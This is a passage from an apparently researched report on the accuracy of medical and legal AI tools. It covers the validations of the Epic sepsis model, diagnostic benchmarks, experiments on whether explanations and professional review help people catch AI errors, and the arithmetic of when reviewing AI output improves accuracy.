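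Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis", but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would have learned how well the model predicted something slightly different from what its doctors wanted it to predict.

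The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly repeats their own suspicion. Such a score may look accurate in stored records but rise too late to warn anyone. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) later tested the model at two county emergency departments and found that its alerts lacked meaningful sensitivity and that random alerts would have had similar specificity.

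Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in live use on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonably good guide to performance in live use.

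| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The differences between sites were still large. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did worse in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large specialist hospitals. Patients there had more complex illnesses, and most sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department. The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the underlying rate of sepsis.

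The last row of the table shows a gap in the evidence. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC doesn't measure the model's accuracy for them.

The accuracy figure also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the table counts a patient as correctly flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether this patient is about to develop sepsis. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the model's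 second version had an AUC of 0.86 when counting hospital stays and 0.62 when counting individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so some alerts might have been counted as correct partly because of their effect on doctors. The researchers were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. They advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, much as London wanted hospitals to keep auditing their systems. Their study wasn't designed to test whether the model saves lives.

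### How current systems compare with doctors

On written tests of diagnosis, the newest systems do far better than doctors. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who were allowed to look things up got about 36% right. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes them as general physicians, not specialists in each disease.

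One patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. It then ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The test is more realistic than an exam question because the system starts with little information and has to ask for the rest. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a program called the Gatekeeper supplies findings on request. If the system orders a medical test that the original case doesn't describe, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so the exercise is still a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on a separate set of emergency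 cases, but that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at an American medical centre.

Neither 83% nor 36% is likely to be the success rate in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have common illnesses. The gap between AI and doctors may also be smaller there. *Performance evaluation of large language models* (2026) tested three older models on the records of 154 emergency patients with common acute illnesses at a Chinese hospital. The models got 86% to 90% of the main diagnoses right, while junior doctors got 77.5%. The models therefore led by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 47 in Microsoft's test. The two tests also used different models and doctors, so the case mix may explain only part of the difference.

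Other comparisons also favour AI. In another *Science* paper, from April 2026, researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses, graded at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital, matched or often outperformed the doctors'. These were real patients, but the hospital had already treated them. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a system called Doctorina beat each of eight physicians at naming the correct primary care diagnosis, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each comparison covered only about 30 cases, so the smallest lead amounted to two patients.

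A model with a high overall score can still be weak at one stage of a doctor's work. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms) and better at the final diagnosis and at managing the patient. Newer models may have closed this gap, but a doctor who consults one of the tested models early in a case should look at its score for differential diagnosis.

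*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) objects more generally that such studies are unfair to physicians because everyone works from text written by another clinician, who has already examined the patient and chosen what to record. The paper goes too far in calling the studies' conclusions scientifically invalid, since the studies do show that the systems are better at diagnosing from text, and doctors often use AI by typing in a summary of the case. But a good result from an experienced doctor's notes may not carry over to notes by a junior doctor who missed the important finding, or to a patient's own description of the symptoms.

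### How accurate legal tools are

The most frequently quoted error rates for legal AI come from tests of older products, so they don't show how often a tool that a lawyer would use today makes errors. Williams cites a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and co-authors in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly. Varun Magesh and co-authors later found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries.

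More recent studies test different things. In one that Williams describes, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's, but they judged which answer would be better for students and did not score the answers against a known standard. GPT-5's perfect score in a comparison with 61 federal judges came from versions of a single road accident case, so it is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-5 would be in a case about an old debt.

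Patty Liu and co-authors tested in 2026 whether AI systems could find citation errors that researchers had planted in legal briefs. The system that found the most caught 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably detected cases that didn't exist, but not wrong page references or descriptions that misrepresented what a case said. A lawyer could therefore rely on such a checker to tell her whether a case is real, but much less to tell her whether it supports her argument. Liu and co-authors also found that newer models do not always invent less than older ones.

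Williams concludes that lawyers lack the evidence they need, because each of these studies covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. In a 2026 survey he cites, 83% of heads of corporate legal departments could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

### Whether an error rate can apply to a legal document

Williams also sees a deeper problem, which he explains by comparison with document review. In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to find relevant documents, and American courts have accepted this for over a decade because lawyers can measure how well it works. Suppose a company hands over 100,000 emails. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,000, find that 200 are relevant, and see that the software marked 160 of those. They can conclude that it found 80% of the relevant emails in the whole collection, give or take 6 percentage points.

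This estimate is trustworthy because the sample comes from the same collection the lawyers are working with. Williams argues that no similar estimate is possible for a document that an AI system writes. In his view, statistical methods don't apply to a brief because it isn't a sample from a fixed population, and a judgement about one brief doesn't carry over to another. Checking a brief can also take as much work as writing it. A rate is not always the right standard either, because one invented case in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant emails.

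The claim about statistics goes too far. The radiologist is also looking at one particular patient's scan, but she can still use a good trial on similar patients to estimate how often a flag will be right. Researchers can test a legal tool in the same way, on hundreds of tasks with known answers. If it correctly answers 475 of 500 questions about time limits, and the lawyer's question is similar, 95% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Williams himself calls for error rates for each task, which would be pointless if they could never guide a lawyer on a new document.

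A more modest version of his argument still holds, namely that existing tests seldom match the lawyer's task closely enough. In one of his examples, a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents asks it to draft arguments from many long ones. Its success with the summaries gives her little evidence about how well it will draft the arguments. Briefs also differ from one another much more than questions about time limits do, so it is harder to say which past briefs resemble the new one.

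A lawyer also has to convert a tool's error rate per citation into an error rate per brief. If the tool gets 99% of its citations right and its errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. If the errors cluster in obscure areas of law, most briefs will have none and a few will have several, so the lawyer needs to know which areas those are.

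Law firms can narrow the gap by testing a tool on their own closed files, as hospitals can test the sepsis model on their own patients. For the debt question, a firm might test the tool on 200 old questions about time limits to which the firm knows the answers. Ideally, it would choose matters no model could have read about in training, and repeat the test when the tool or the law changes. Many small firms and legal aid offices could not afford this, so Williams wants computer scientists to build shared tests, and tools that lawyers can run without technical expertise.

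### Telling users how accurate a system is on similar cases

Uneven accuracy is less of a problem for users who know where a system is weak. The system in the earlier example is 98% accurate for unscarred lungs and 68% for scarred ones. If the radiologist is right 85% of the time in both groups and knows only the system's overall accuracy of 95%, she does best to follow it every time, and 500 of the 10,000 patients get a wrong reading. If she knows the separate figures, she can follow the system for unscarred lungs and her own judgement for scarred ones, which reduces the wrong readings to 330 (180 for unscarred lungs and 150 for scarred ones).

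*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use such information. The 272 participants were members of the public, not doctors or lawyers. Each judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as their age, education and working hours. Most participants also saw predictions from an AI model that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Average score |
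|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy, and the accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the participants without AI. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made people more willing to follow it, but they could not tell from that accuracy which predictions to doubt. It also gave them little reason to prefer the AI's judgement to their own, because people working alone were right almost as often as the AI.

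The improvement from 79.6% to 81.5% was small, less than one extra correct answer out of 40. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so assignment to it was not fully random, and they tested each score only against that group's.

Earlier experiments mostly had similar results. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw how uncertain the AI was about each case did slightly better than people who saw only its predictions. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail did better, mainly because they relied on it more in other cases.

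Some evidence also favours overall accuracy figures. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people trying to spot computer-generated faces did better when they knew how accurate their AI helper was. But even those who knew it was right 90% of the time scored only 65%, so they would have done much better by always following it. An overall figure may be most useful when the system is far better than the user, because the user then has less need to know where it is weak.

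Accuracy figures for similar cases can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues produced theirs by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, and it was right only 66% of the time. They also chose the cases so that half of the AI's wrong predictions came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with people who saw no figure, participants were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was low and more likely to follow it when the figure was high. A high figure multiplied the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 1.9 if it showed the accuracy for similar people, and by 2.8 if it showed the AI's confidence.

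In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply these results to physicians and write that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original data do not support this, since participants in that situation made more mistakes with the information than without it. The information seemed to mislead them less than the confidence score did, but the difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist who sees that a system is 98% accurate for patients with unscarred lungs may likewise be less inclined to look again, even though it is wrong about one in fifty of them.

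## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A radiologist who knows that a system is 98% accurate for patients like hers still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. An explanation could help if it gave her something to check on the scan she is reading. Holm and others want explanations so that doctors and patients can deliberate together, but many people also expect them to expose mistakes. Researchers can test that expectation by giving people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow the right ones and the wrong ones.

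### What the common explanations show

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which parts of an image most affected the output | What the system detected there |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases that the system treats as close to this one | Which resemblance mattered |
| Local approximation | How small changes to this case would raise or lower the output | How the system behaves in other cases |
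| Written rationale | Medical or legal reasons for the answer | Whether those reasons helped to produce it |
| Visible reasoning | Steps that a language model writes on the way to its answer | Any computation that never appears in the text |
| Citations | Sources that supposedly support the answer | Sources that point the other way |

Heat maps can be coarse. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with chest X-rays, used a network that reduces each image to a 7-by-7 grid of squares. A heat map made from that grid can highlight a square, but the square may contain a rib and a blood vessel as well as a small tumour.

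The best-known local approximation is LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the system on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For a pneumonia patient, the formula might show that being over 80 added six percentage points to the predicted risk of death and that having asthma subtracted four. Some copies may describe patients who could not exist, and a second run with different copies can produce a different formula.

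Some tools support their answers with similar past cases, but show only cases with the same label as the answer. If such a tool mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user sees melanomas that resemble the mole and none of the harmless moles that resemble it just as closely. These cases look like independent evidence of melanoma, although the tool selected them to match its answer.

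### The dermatology study

*Nature Medicine* published a large test of these methods in August 2026. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the paper and describes the experiments. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the main figures from the published version, which match those in the earlier one.

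In one experiment, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI classified the same photographs, getting 10 right and 2 wrong. Every participant saw its predictions and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The table covers participants who first judged the photographs on their own, and gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answers.

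| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Kinds of support that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, written rationales raised agreement with the AI by 4.8 points when it was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The rationales therefore made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them choose when to do so.

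People with rationales still had the largest overall gain because the AI was right about five out of six photographs. If both effects stayed the same size, people would do worse with rationales than with the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

In one case, the AI labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, with the rationale that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was unusual enough for the description to seem to fit. A lay person could see the uneven shape but had no way of knowing how much it mattered. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that rationales also made people more confident in their wrong answers, and that people found vague or generic ones more convincing.

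The other main experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with no list to choose from. Working alone, they put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction raised this figure by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the prediction with a written rationale raised it by 17.7, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw.

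Xu attributes this resilience to expertise. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. And a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis deferred to a mistake without lowering her accuracy.

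Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also classed more students than physicians as "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI did. However, someone who ignored the AI and knew little about skin disease could also meet that definition.

Rationales more clearly helped the physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). With written rationales, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could help patients, because a physician who recognizes that she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

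Among physicians who received written rationales, the share counted as deferential was 19 points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before forming their own than for those who saw it afterward. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

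Real consultations differ from both tasks. The participants had one photograph and no medical history. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its rationales sound confident. A newer model that expressed doubt about an ambiguous mole might mislead fewer people.

### The brain-scan study

Explanations did better in a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 and summarised in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers (other physicians and trainees) looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

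Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. With this help, a reader who would otherwise diagnose 80% of scans correctly would diagnose about 88% correctly. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time, probably because readers had to check the marked areas.

The figure of 1.84 includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), an abstract of what appears to be the same trial, comes closer to showing this. It reports that annotations reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The comparison must be with the prediction alone, because readers can only under-rely on advice they have received.

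### Why the two studies differ

The studies conflict less than they first appear to. In the brain-scan trial, the mistake that lowered accuracy most was rejecting correct advice, often when the reader was uncertain. Anything that made readers more willing to accept the AI's answers would have raised their accuracy, since four in five of those answers were right. The lay people in the dermatology study also became more accurate overall, without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The odds ratio for the brain scans covers only correct advice, so it cannot show whether a misplaced annotation misled readers or alerted them to the AI's mistake.

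There is still reason to expect annotations to work better on a brain scan than on a photograph of a mole. A small bleed can be hard to find among dozens of images, but it is easier to confirm once someone has marked it. With a mole, the place to look is already obvious, and the hard part is knowing what its appearance means. A heat map doesn't help with that, and although a rationale can, a lay person cannot easily check it.

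*A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they were simpler than the task, but not when following them was as hard as solving the problem. Paying people for correct decisions also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people sometimes fail to check the AI's answers because checking takes effort.

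The readers also differed. Everyone in the brain-scan trial had some medical training, so they knew roughly what blood looks like on a scan and could reject an annotation that pointed to healthy tissue. But training does not guarantee that explanations will help. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but the effect of adding explanations varied by sonographer, and some did worse with them.

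### The dispute over post hoc explanations

In a 2021 article in *Science*, Boris Babic and his co-authors argued against post hoc explanations. They argued that a simple model fitted to an opaque model's outputs supplies only rationalisations, which give doctors a false sense of understanding. Two very similar patients may also receive quite different explanations. They urged regulators to focus instead on evidence of safety and effectiveness, much as London does.

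*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* had already posed a dilemma for defenders of these methods. If the simple model always agrees with the opaque one, a hospital can use the simple model instead. If they sometimes disagree, the explanation is sometimes false. This is a strong argument against approximating a whole system, but a weaker one against methods like LIME, whose formula only has to match the opaque model for patients similar to the one in question. An approximation can be accurate over a small range even if it fails over a large one, just as a flat map works well for a town but badly distorts the whole world.

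*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate an AI system's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve users' functional understanding of the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

Functional understanding means knowing how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, without knowing the computation in between. Suppose that heat maps for a hospital's chest scans keep highlighting the label that a portable X-ray machine prints in the corner. Even if the heat maps do not match the computation exactly, the radiologist can see from them that the system may be recognising the machine instead of the disease. Researchers can test this understanding by asking users to predict the system's output for new cases, although Kayser and colleagues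 consider this difficult in radiology because the predictions are so nuanced.

Whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on the method and the task. The brain-scan trial supports it for annotations. In *Fool Me Once?*, 85 doctors and medical students judged whether an AI system's findings on chest X-rays were correct. Overall, they did no better with heat maps, written rationales or both than with no explanation.

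Approximate explanations can also help a doctor justify a decision, but often by leading her to better evidence. If a heat map draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow and she recognises it as a tumour, she can defend her diagnosis by describing the shadow, whether or not the heat map matched the model's computation. If she sees nothing there, she can tell the patient very little based on the map.

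Both sides in this dispute focus more on whether an explanation matches the model than on whether it exposes mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* observes that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong, and that the user may still accept the answer. For example, a faithful account of the pneumonia models' asthma rule would have alerted only someone who knew how dangerous asthma is.

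### Visible reasoning and deference

Many language models write out steps before they answer. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written, or a label such as "evaluating". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this display encourages users to defer to the model, because the steps resemble a person thinking and so lead users to see the model as capable of judgement. But people don't defer to everyone who can think. Users defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do, and the common idea that machines are precise and objective encourages that belief.

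When a system appears to reason about its answers, users may credit it with abilities that nobody has tested. A model that detects pneumonia might fail on a rarer lung disease, but users may assume it has broader medical knowledge because a person who reads chest scans well usually does.

The paper also cites an earlier study in which some explanations contradicted known medical facts. The contradictions were a clear sign that something was wrong, but some participants explained them away, saying "the model must know something I don't".

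The paper concludes that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. This goes further than the evidence, because the paper offers an argument rather than an experiment and acknowledges that visible reasoning does not always increase deference. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

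Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice do not clearly show this.

| Form of advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
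|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with reasoning as when it was just a brief diagnosis. Errors in the reasoning also didn't stop them from accepting a correct diagnosis. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mostly on its own merits. They did much worse with the list of five, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged them from considering a sixth possibility.

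Some of the gain probably came from better answers, since asking GPT-4 to explain step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. But when they looked only at cases where the three forms of advice were all right or all wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Neither analysis is conclusive because there were so few cases, and the 30.4% figure is based on only four of them.

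The experiment is therefore mild evidence that showing specialists an AI's reasoning does not make them accept more errors, but it does not show that the reasoning helps them catch errors. It also provides little evidence about patients. The lay people in the dermatology study followed more wrong answers when they saw a written rationale, and they would be no better able to check a longer chain of reasoning.

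### Citations a reader can check

A citation gives the reader something outside the system to examine. If an AI tool cites a statute, a lawyer can read the statute and check whether it supports the answer, even if the tool found it only after producing the answer.

Citations help only if someone reads the sources. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which citations raised people's trust in an AI system's answers even when the citations were random. It also cites a 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, in which fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to check the summary against its source. Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than people searching the web, but a page full of case names may also reassure them.

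Even a real source may not support the claim. Suppose the lawyer finds a letter in which the debtor acknowledged the debt, and an AI tool answers that the letter restarted the time limit, citing England's Limitation Act 1980. Checking the citation could involve several steps:

1. Does the source exist? The Act does, and a legal database will confirm it in seconds.
2. Does it contain the rule? It does provide that a written and signed acknowledgement can restart the time limit for a debt.
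3. Does the rule apply to these facts? Under the Act, an acknowledgement has no such effect once the limit has expired. If the debtor wrote the letter in the seventh year after the debt fell due, the six-year limit had already passed and the claim is still out of time.
4. Is there anything that points the other way? The tool may have left out a later case or a special rule, and the lawyer can discover that only by searching for herself.

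In this example, the wrong answer passes the first two checks and fails the third. A lawyer who confirmed only that the Act exists would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right. The automated citation checkers that Liu and co-authors tested were reliable only for the first check. Checking whether a source exists is still worthwhile, because it would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

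### When an explanation counts as evidence

Kayser and colleagues measured what happens when an explanation is better or worse than the answer it accompanies. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the answer is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow but attributes it to the wrong disease.

When good explanations accompanied right answers and poor ones accompanied wrong answers, readers who saw both a heat map and a written rationale were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than readers with no explanation. When this pairing was reversed, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Good written rationales for wrong answers were especially misleading, making readers about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Explanations made no difference overall because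 these gains and losses cancelled out.

The readers rated written rationales highest, even though rationales alone led them to accept more wrong answers than heat maps did. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with rationales, when the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose between explanation methods by asking its doctors which they preferred could easily choose the more misleading one.

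An explanation helps justify relying on an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong and the reader can see the difference. Suppose a system is right about 80% of scans, and the radiologist finds its explanations convincing 90% of the time when it is right.

| How often explanations of wrong answers also seem convincing | Chance the answer is right if the explanation convinces her | Chance the answer is right if it does not |
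|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |

In the top row, the explanation tells her nothing, so she should rely on the system as much as she would without the explanation. In the bottom row, an unconvincing explanation is a good reason to order another test. The rates depend on the reader as well as the method, so an explanation that would alert a dermatologist may be useless to a patient. A hospital can estimate the rates for its own radiologists by showing them explanations for old scans with known answers, without telling them which of the system's answers were wrong.

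## Whether review by a professional catches AI errors

Many rules about AI treat careful professional review as sufficient protection against AI mistakes, as Williams found in the New York courts. Review protects people only if the reviewer rejects wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Appropriate reliance therefore depends on two rates, which Williams describes as how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

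### How review can make results worse

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. A radiologist reviews every answer, overriding 5% of the right ones and correcting 30% of the wrong ones.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers she changes | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Right after her review | 855 | 30 | 885 |

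Her review lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. She rejects only 5% of the right answers, but because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, she would have to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy.

In general, if the system's accuracy is a, and the reviewer spoils a share s of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

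This is higher than a only if f is greater than s × a / (1 − a). The table applies this condition to a reviewer who changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the AI | Share of wrong answers she must fix to break even |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | Impossible |

Review becomes harder to do well as systems improve. If a system is 98% accurate and a reviewer corrects 30% of its mistakes, review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 0.6% of the system's right answers.

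The calculation compares review only with always following the system. If the radiologist would be right only 80% of the time without AI, her patients are still much better off with reviewed results that are right 88.5% of the time. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 30 mistakes she fixed were missed cancers and the 45 she introduced were needless second scans, most patients would prefer the reviewed results. When there are more than two possible answers, she may also replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

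### Early experiments on under-reliance and over-reliance

Buijsman describes two older experiments that show the two ways of failing. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants answered, saw the output of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Participants with the AI scored 53.9% and a control group without it scored 55.5%, even though everyone earned extra money for correct answers.

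Reluctance to accept the AI's answers can't fully explain that result. If people who were right 55.5% of the time had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their score would have risen by 8 or 9 percentage points. Either they switched in the wrong cases or the two groups differed to begin with.

In a 2022 experiment, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI system to help evaluate 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less, so they seem to have relied more on the AI. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which helped them with the weaker system but hurt them with the stronger one.

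### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

Seeing what happened to each patient might help a reviewer catch more mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians imagined they were treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

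The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically to the drug. The drug worked in one experiment and had no effect in the other. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
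| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the physicians withheld it from nearly half of the patients labelled "low sensitivity", who would have benefited as much as the others. When the drug was useless, the physicians thought it worked for everyone, especially patients labelled "highly sensitive".

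The labels also affected what the physicians could learn. In the experiment with the effective drug, they treated on average about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left too few untreated to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the experiment with the useless drug, they had enough untreated "low sensitivity" patients to make the comparison. They left about 19 of the 30 untreated and saw roughly 13 of those recover, the same proportion as among the patients they treated. They still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for this group.

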